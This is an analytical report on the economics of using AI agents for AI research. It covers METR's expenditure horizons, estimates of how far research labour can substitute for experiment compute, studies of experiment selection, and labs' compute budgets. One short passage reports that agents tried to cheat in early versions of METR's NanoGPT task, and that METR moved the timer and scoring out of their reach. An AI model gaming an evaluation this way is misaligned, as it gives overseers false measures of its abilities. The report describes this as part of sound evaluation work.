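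The cost of human research therefore depends on pay divided by speed. If labs pay so much mainly because they are bidding against each other for scarce staff, most of the rise in the horizon is real. If they pay for people who get more done per hour, high pay gives them much less reason to use agents for this work. We can't tell which is true from the speedrun, because its contributors were mostly volunteers and METR assumed their wage. Some of them may be people a lab would pay $625 an hour. In that case, the sixteen hours are already those of a highly paid researcher, and $10,000 per 1% is the better estimate.

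### Limits of the NanoGPT study

METR's set-up was inefficient, but a better one would barely change the horizon. If Opus 4.8 had made its 1.44% gain at no cost, its horizon at $2,500 per 1% would have been $3,600 instead of $3,300. The cost saving would change far more, because the lab would keep the money that the agent spent on unnecessary experiments, which is a good reason for a lab to look at the cost saving as well as the horizon.

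The speedrun is a small problem, and its results are unusually quick to check. A run takes less than two minutes, so an agent can test hundreds of ideas. By contrast, METR notes that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on computing power before the true value of a change to a frontier model's training is clear. The speedrun is probably a better guide to frontier work that is cheaper to check, such as making inference faster. Its ideas can also be useful at larger scale. Contestants invented the Muon optimiser for NanoGPT, and other developers later adopted it widely.

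We can draw a line for human progress on the speedrun only because that progress has been regular. Where progress comes from a few breakthroughs after months of work, we would learn little about either people or agents from a short comparison.

The models' training could also distort the results. In runs that started from a much older record, Opus 4.7 described its changes as known speedrun improvements and named techniques from later records. METR didn't count those runs as evidence, and it found no sign that any model had information about records after number 78. But OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on the speedrun. If they do, the agents' early gains would overstate how well they would do on a new problem. On the other hand, an AI had already produced at least one of the improvements in record 78, so the agents may have had fewer easy gains left to find.

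Agents also tried to cheat in early versions of the task. In response, METR moved the timer and the final scoring into files the agent couldn't edit, and checked that training started from an untrained model. A lab that judges agents by a single number needs similar protection, or its agent's curve will include false gains.

### Newer models

METR's study left out models that were already available or about to be released. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* suggests that three of them, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could change the results. It cites Anthropic's report that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and achieves similar performance in 26% fewer steps on average. Fewer steps alone would mostly lower the agent's costs, which barely affects the horizon. A model that could make harder improvements would raise it.

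There is some evidence that newer models get further. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related contest, the NanoGPT optimiser speedrun. It scores each model by the share of the gap between a starting program and the human record that its best run closed. Fable 5 closed 81.7% in 8.7 days, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% in 3.0 days, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% in 1.1 days.

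Some of that difference comes from the length of the runs. Judging by the scores listed for the first 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap by then, Opus 4.8 about 16% and GPT-5.5 about 8%. Fable 5 already led at that point, and it doubled its first day's progress over the following week.

Prime Intellect's results don't give an expenditure horizon, because the company, which sells computing power, measured time instead of money and used each model's best run. A lab would pay for the other runs too. Getting closer to an existing record is also easier than beating one, since a model may have learned some of the published ideas. None of the models reached the human record.

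In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially and that models are better at coding than at tasks that need judgement.

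This trend looks more favourable to agents than the NanoGPT study does. It covers newer models, and METR's tasks are self-contained, while the speedrun starts from a program that experts have improved for two years. METR warned in July that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms. The horizons of $0 to $3,300 are likely out of date because agents have kept improving, but we can't tell from that improvement what the new ones would be.

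The weakness in judgement matters for research. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated test designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. No inference budget would have made an agent a substitute for METR's researchers on test design, because an expenditure horizon requires some useful output.

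*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026), a report for Epoch AI, also concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### How reliable the human comparison is

These comparisons all depend on how well the human baseline was measured. METR's time horizons use the average time of people who completed each task, which leaves out those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

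Expenditure horizons are also more reliable for ranking models than as absolute values. A mistake in the human cost affects every model, so METR expects the ranking to hold despite it, and Opus 4.8 does come out ahead of GPT-5.5 at two of the three human costs. But a lab choosing between an agent and a researcher needs the absolute value.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A lab can't assume that an agent whose horizon has grown tenfold can replace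 ten times as much of a researcher's work.

Ordinary work inside labs may be even harder for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

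The ratios probably overstate how much benchmarks exaggerate agents' abilities. Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations from a general index of AI ability, not METR's measurements. Some of the tasks that employees give agents may also be impossible as stated, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could succeed 80% of the time. But OpenAI's finding that agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff give them also suggests that benchmarks exaggerate.

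### People working with agents

The NanoGPT study compares people working alone with agents working alone, but labs mostly combine the two. METR expects a combination to do better than either alone if people choose well when to use the agent. In the apple-picking model, the agent would make the improvements it can reach cheaply, and people would work on the rest.

People don't always choose well when to use AI. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that more recent models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work much faster. The trial therefore probably underestimated the speedup.

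METR has since tried a different design, in which every participant has an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for further training of a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

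The newer model saved about 3.6 hours of a person's time on this task. That time is worth $540 for a researcher at $150 an hour and $2,250 for one at $625, if both save the same amount of time. A lab would gain from using Fable 5 as long as the extra inference and experiments cost less than the time saved is worth.

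## Whether research labour can stand in for experiments

Saving a researcher 3.6 hours is worth 3.6 hours of pay only if the lab has enough chips for the extra experiments they would run in that time. The value of agents therefore depends on how far extra labour, from people or machines, can substitute for experiment compute when the supply of compute is fixed.

### The elasticity of substitution

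Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. A widely used one is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of research progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually restate it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Because σ is the same for every combination of inputs, they call this formula the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

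If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can raise progress without limit even when compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits progress however much labour is added. At σ = 0, a lab needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs a driver for every bus, so extra labour alone adds nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α).

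Suppose α is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so Y is also 1. The lab then uses agents to raise its labour a hundredfold with the same chips. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and Y rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², which makes progress about 30 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and Y rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), which makes progress just under twice as fast.

The table gives the speed of progress for other values of σ. Its last column assumes that an extra hour of labour was worth $500 before the increase and that the lab values each unit of progress the same throughout.

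| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour | Value of one more hour at × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling | $275 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling | $50 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 | $17 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | $5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | $0.20 |

The earlier calculations valued each hour an agent saves at the researcher's pay. That is reasonable for the first hours agents supply, but it can become far too high once they supply most of the labour. With σ at 0.5, a lab that already has a hundred times as much labour as before would lose money by spending a dollar on tokens to save another hour.

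When research labour is abundant, extra labour is worth less and extra compute is worth more if labour is a poor substitute for experiments. With a hundred times the labour, doubling experiment compute speeds up progress by 8% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2, and by 98% if σ is 0.5. Cheap agents are therefore worth much less to a lab whose research depends on experiments that nothing else can replace.

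### What labs' past spending suggests

One way to estimate σ is to see how labs respond to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a lab that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. If the relative price of researchers doubles, compute per researcher should quadruple if σ is 2 but rise only 41% if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared each lab's pay with the rental price of the GPUs it probably used. They had 27 observations, each for one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

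The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu changed how they measured compute. A training run that was a serious experiment in 2018 would be tiny today, so a lab may need ever larger experiments to learn anything useful. They therefore replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its own models, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

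Both estimates rely on the growing share of labs' research spending that went to compute. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. Labs responded by buying so much more of it that its share rose, as we would expect if compute was replacing labour. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than pay, because training runs grew so quickly. If labs needed those experiments and couldn't replace them with labour, compute's share would also have risen.

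Whitfill and Wu's checks mostly left this disagreement in place. With data from 2020 onwards, the two estimates were 1.49 and −0.77, and with DeepMind alone they were 2.30 and −0.01. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. A σ below 1 puts a ceiling on how much research can speed up, but at 0.89, with α at 0.5, research could still become about 300 times faster before reaching it.

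The second estimate depends most on research compute, for which the data are weakest. Labs don't publish this figure, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run is constant, so they couldn't observe how labs respond to changes in it. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the wages from sources such as job postings, and their headcounts include staff who do no research.

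*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error in the ratio wouldn't change either estimate of σ if it were the same factor every year, but it would if the factor drifted over the decade. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

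### Estimates from budget shares and researchers' guesses

If a lab divides its research money well, the last dollar it spends on labour adds as much to progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. Labour's share of the budget, as a fraction, then equals the percentage rise in progress from 1% more labour. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of this money at OpenAI, with a central figure of 67%.

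On that figure, 10% more labour speeds up research by only about 3%. If σ is 1, 100 times as much labour speeds it up 4.6 times, less than half the table's figure for equal shares. A higher compute share also lowers the ceiling when the inputs are complements. With σ at 0.83, raising α from a half to two-thirds lowers it from 32 to about 7.6.

Labour accounts for a much larger share of spending in research generally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending. At that share, with σ at 1, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research 25 times faster. Ho and Whitfill's share is a guess, but it is the better guide to frontier AI labs because they spend so much more on compute.

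Another approach is to estimate how much researchers would slow down if they lost most of their compute. The post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* suggests, based on guesses and some poll questions, that AI researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. If σ is 1, that implies a weight of 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on labour, so a hundredfold increase in labour would make research about 16 times faster.

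Forecasters need a value for this trade-off even when the evidence is thin. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate research, treats coding labour and experiment compute as mild complements, with the substitution parameter ρ at about −0.155. Its 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research is 2 to about 200 times. At the low end, a lab would have little reason to keep buying agents once it had a few times its present labour, while at the high end it could profitably run enormous numbers of them.

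### The case that experiments are the limit

Interest in σ comes largely from a debate over whether AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which it improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models such an explosion by assuming that labour alone drives progress, and calls that assumption critical. It notes that labour and other inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. Oberfield and Raval, for example, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7.

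Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with α at 0.5, AI research could never go more than about six times faster than today on the same chips, however many AI researchers a lab ran. Forethought puts economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's speed.

These estimates come mostly from industries very unlike AI research, but features of AI research itself also suggest a limit on how far labour can replace experiments. Some ideas help only in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low, so even a large number of agents might have dismissed it if they could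 test only small models.

Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that this is a general pattern. The compute needed to reach a given level in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, fell 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to about 16-fold and 3.4-fold. They also describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the training run is large enough to use it. A lab in that position would have to buy more chips before new ideas could help it.

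Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* states that AI labs are short of computing power for experiments, rather than short of researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, lists compute for large experiments and the time experiments take to run among the potential bottlenecks.

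When researchers wait for GPUs, it shows that compute is scarce at the current number of staff, but not that σ is low, because a lab can be short of something it could partly replace. With σ at 2, a researcher would still gain from more GPUs and might still wait for them, but could make good use of the waiting time.

Research takes time as well as compute. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many excellent researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes. They would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. In a July 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell adds that millions of automated researchers would also need ways to divide and coordinate their work and combine the results. A lab may therefore gain less from a hundredfold increase in agents than the CES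 formula predicts, whatever the value of σ.

### Getting more from the same chips

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that good researchers get more information from experiments on the same chips. The researchers Forethought interviewed expected gains from better experiment design, fewer subtle bugs, better allocation of resources and faster analysis. For instance, if faulty code wastes a fifth of a lab's experiment compute, fixing the code gives the lab 25% more useful experiments. The lab can make that gain only once, but its choice of experiments might keep improving.

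In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly by separating the choice of experiments from the coding. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model under test or a human expert described experiments, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried them out. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU. The score, called the compute multiplier, compares the GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same result.

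The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the GPU time of the best expert attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

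In the CES formula, choosing experiments better has the same effect as adding compute. The lab with σ at 0.5 and a hundred times its old labour progressed at 1.98 times its original speed. If its agents also got 2.3 times as much from each GPU hour, it would progress at about 4.5 times the original speed. Adding more agents of the old quality could never raise its speed above twice the original. A lab could therefore still gain a lot from agents that choose experiments better than its researchers do, even where labour and compute are strong complements.

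Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks favour this kind of gain because the model received a clear score on each submission, usually in less than ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts in that comparison still had the score, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who lacked it too.

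The models also differed from the experts in how they ran experiments. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, and usually bundled several training runs into one experiment. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The tasks may not have required one.

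Newer models also reach a good result much sooner in a run, but their final results have improved less. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of the final result, relative to the expert's, has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) reports savings of a similar kind from a study at Meta. An agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 research tasks. At each step it wrote 15 possible changes to its program, a language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. It took about 15 hours to match what an agent without this selection achieved in 24.

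Part of the improvement came from small pilot experiments. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent scored 0.684 without selection, 0.711 when the model chose by reasoning alone, and 0.729 when it ran pilot experiments first. Running all 15 candidates at every step and keeping the best raised the score to 0.748 but took far more compute, and no method of choosing among the same candidates could have added much more. Selection with pilot experiments achieved about 70% of the gain from full testing.

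A lab could skip an experiment if a model could predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

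Extra compute can add little when the research labour using it is poor. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex did research on eight H100 GPUs instead of less powerful ones. The average score an automated reviewer gave its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent's experiment design was the limiting factor. This fits the idea that labour and compute are complements.

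### When extra inference is cheaper than extra experiments

A lab can also use more inference to plan each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tried this by making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and set rules for stopping an experiment early. It used GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently as at its normal maximum effort, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so efficiency may not have improved. Each run cost 53% more.

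On tasks this small, the extra reasoning costs more than it saves. Forty hours of GPU time cost $100 at the study's price of $2.50 an hour, and a multiplier of 1.38 saves about $28 of that. Judging by the average cost of an Opus 5.5 run, the extra reasoning cost roughly $140. If the experiments had cost $10,000 and the extra reasoning still cost $140, the saving would have been about $2,750, or twenty times the cost of the reasoning.

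Inference is therefore the better substitute where experiments are most expensive. We also have the least evidence about those experiments, since nobody has published a comparable test at frontier scale.

### Cheaper experiments and larger models

Research on AI can also reduce the compute that AI experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that ability on the same chips.

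A sceptic can answer that the models worth studying also grow. If an experiment has to use, say, 1% of the lab's compute to be informative, the lab can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its software is. Forethought replies that researchers may learn to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments, and that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has already fallen over the past ten years without an apparent slowdown in progress.

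The second reply is good evidence that near-frontier experiments and labour are not perfect complements. If they were, progress would have slowed as those experiments became scarcer. But labs also hired many more people and bought many more chips over the same ten years, so we can't tell whether labour, smaller experiments or something else made up for the decline. A lab that added only agents would be relying on labour alone to make up for it.

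Whether small experiments are good enough probably depends on the kind of research. They often are for work on faster inference, but the benefits of a new architecture may appear only at scale. Forethought argues that a lab would turn to whichever kinds of research benefit most from abundant labour, such as the tools and instructions around a model, and that only one of these routes needs to work. But progress by that route may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe how rapid progress on one part of a system can stall when the parts that AI can't improve make up most of the cost.

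They give the example of a process with two necessary steps, each taking half the compute. If agents cut the compute for one step tenfold, the total falls by 45%. Another tenfold cut to that step saves only about 8% of what remains, because the other step now uses almost all the compute.

### Why past data may not hold for abundant agents

According to Forethought, most estimates of σ in economics come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold. Agents could change that ratio by a factor of hundreds. In the earlier example, doubling labour raises progress by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that ordinary errors in the data could hide. With a hundred times the labour, progress is fifteen times as high if σ is 2 as it is if σ is 0.5.

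The labs' own history covers a wider range, but between 2014 and 2024 they gave each researcher far more compute, whereas agents would give each unit of compute far more labour. Whitfill and Wu's estimates describe how well chips replaced people, and the CES formula assumes that the same relationship holds when labour replaces chips. No lab has yet tested that assumption by greatly increasing labour without increasing compute.

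Past data also count workers but mostly ignore their skill and speed. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that a lab would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one. If that is even roughly right, the gains from better agents could be much larger than the gains from more agents of the same ability. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably do little for research.

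A lab might also reorganise its work to use abundant labour. Long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Factories have taken years to do this. Forethought thinks very fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks, though any new method that needs testing would have to wait for experimental results.

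Existing estimates of the returns to research may also overstate how productive research labour is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that these estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on larger training runs. If compute had grown slowly, the same researchers would have achieved less, and so would AI agents that replaced them.

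Forethought concludes that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. In the example with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research 6 to 10 times faster. Disagreement is wider about much larger increases. At σ = 0.83, compute does not become a severe limit until labour has grown by several more factors of ten. Forethought still gives only a 10–40% chance that software progress alone would yield a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training compute within a year.

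*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* uses a different model and concludes that the model's most important unknown can't yet be measured and has no historical analogue. Researchers who build these models agree more on the need for evidence than on any value of σ.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by looking at the combined effect of better AI on research. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold speedup from Claude over a period in which Claude models gained about 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They expect the gain to research as a whole to be smaller still, because labour is only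 one of its inputs.

That calculation leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that since December 2025 these improvements have added the equivalent of about 15% more experiment compute for each point on the index. Including them in the model makes a self-sustaining acceleration plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and the lab spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the acceleration can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any lab relied on the agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

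A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill proposed randomising compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the full experiment as informative but expensive. A lab could make it cheaper by using agents as the labour, because it would then need to randomise only tokens and GPU hours.

A survey would be cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Doubling is probably too small a change to distinguish high σ from low σ, because the answers would differ by only about 13 percentage points. Asking about ten times the labour would work better, since progress would rise 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. Managers who already use agents heavily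 could answer partly from experience.

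## How a lab divides scarce compute

Because agents compete with a lab's other work for chips, the lab has to decide how much of its compute to give them.

### Four uses for the same chips

Serving customers brings in revenue immediately. A final training run, which produces a model for release, can occupy many of a lab's chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $350 million.

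Experiments make up the rest of model development. Labs test ideas at several scales, rehearse large runs, train models they never release, and generate synthetic data (training text written by a model). Agents that write code and monitor runs for the lab's staff also need chips.

Training and experiments also involve a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. A lab's total inference is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it uses to serve customers or run its own agents.

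Chips can move between these uses fairly easily. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud suppliers.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason why a lab should not spend nearly all its compute on either training or inference. A lab can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it use more inference, so if one of the two budgets were tiny, moving a little money into it from the other would probably improve the answers overall.

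### What labs spend on each use

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs for the models it released took about $500 million of the $5 billion. The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They probably exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

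Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations performed than of the spending, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle more often during experiments.

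OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 show total costs of $34 billion. About half of that, or $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This fits Epoch AI's statement that OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending in 2026 is roughly triple its 2025 budget. The $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development would be about 62% of the $17 billion. The remaining 38% is close to the 40% of OpenAI's compute that Epoch AI, in a separate analysis, assumed went to inference.

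Anthropic's prospectus shows that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development, and by one estimate less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, 2026).

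| Company and period | Compute | Research and development | Serving customers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Not available |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | $10.6 billion | At most about $6 billion | About $6 billion in stock, plus salaries |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than half | Less than a third | $3.15 billion |
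| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Not available | Not available | $1.7 billion |

Anthropic's compute cost 2.8 times as much as its staff in the first half of 2026 and nearly six times as much in the third quarter. The staff figures include stock and cover the whole company. If we count only cash pay, compute cost about 16 times as much as staff in the third quarter.

Neither company's figures show separately how much compute its own agents use, but we can make a rough estimate for Anthropic. Neely (2026) notes in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that in April 2026 the staff's use of Claude, valued at list prices, first exceeded the company's monthly spending on personnel, excluding stock. That spending was probably no more than $210 million, its monthly average in the third quarter, when the company was larger. Compute cost about $1.9 billion a month in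 the second quarter. If tokens cost Anthropic between a fifth and two fifths of their list price, the staff's use of Claude took at most 2–5% of the compute bill in April. The share has probably risen since, because the staff's use of Claude has grown very quickly.

More precise figures may follow. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to track how labs allocate compute.

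### What an internal token really costs

The opportunity cost of an agent's tokens is what the same chips would be worth in their best other use. This cost can be far above or below the API price.

In the earlier example, the lab's server generates 10 million tokens an hour, which the lab sells at $10 per million. If the server would otherwise be idle and its electricity costs $2 an hour, a million tokens cost the lab 20 cents.

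If the lab can attract more customers only by cutting its prices, using tokens for its own research costs it less in lost revenue than the API price. Suppose the lab sells 100 million tokens an hour at $10 per million, and would have to cut the price to $9.50 to sell 110 million. Its revenue would rise from $1,000 an hour to $1,045, so the extra 10 million tokens would bring in only $4.50 per million.

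Inference can also cost a lab more than the API price. If a server that generates 10 million tokens an hour could instead run an experiment worth $300 an hour to the lab, each million tokens costs the lab $30.

| What the chips would otherwise do | Cost of a million tokens | Cost of an attempt priced at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | $0.20 | $2 |
| Serve customers won by a price cut | $4.50 | $45 |
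| Serve customers at the API price | $10 | $100 |
| Run an experiment worth $300 an hour | $30 | $300 |

Whether an agent is worth using can depend on what the chips would otherwise do. In the earlier three-hour task, it was worth paying up to $660 per attempt if the researcher cost $750 an hour, and up to $132 if the researcher cost $150. If the chips would otherwise serve customers, an attempt with an API price of $100 is worthwhile at either rate. If they would otherwise run the $300-an-hour experiment, it is worthwhile only at the $750 rate.

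The opportunity cost also exceeds the API price when a lab has more demand than it can serve but doesn't raise its price. A lab that turns a customer away then loses the sale and perhaps the customer's future business. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record investment. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said demand for its products was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research.

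Anthropic's accounts suggest how much revenue a lab might give up by using compute for research. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.286 billion, and it used less than a third of its compute, costing under $3 billion, to serve customers. Each dollar of that compute brought in more than $5 of revenue on average, yet Anthropic used most of its compute for research and development. Either it couldn't have sold much more at the same prices, or it expected the last dollar of research compute to be worth several dollars in the future. Both could be true, because the next customer probably brings in less than the average one.

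The cost of a token also varies over time. If customers use a service mainly during working hours, chips are scarce during the day and may be idle at night, when a lab can run agents cheaply. A longer slump in demand would have the same effect. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for its compute under long contracts, while its customers can leave at any time. If many of them left, Anthropic would have spare chips it had already paid for, and running agents on them would cost little more than the electricity.

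The same reasoning works for models that a lab hasn't released. The lab only needs to know how many chip-hours the agent uses and what those hours would be worth in other uses.

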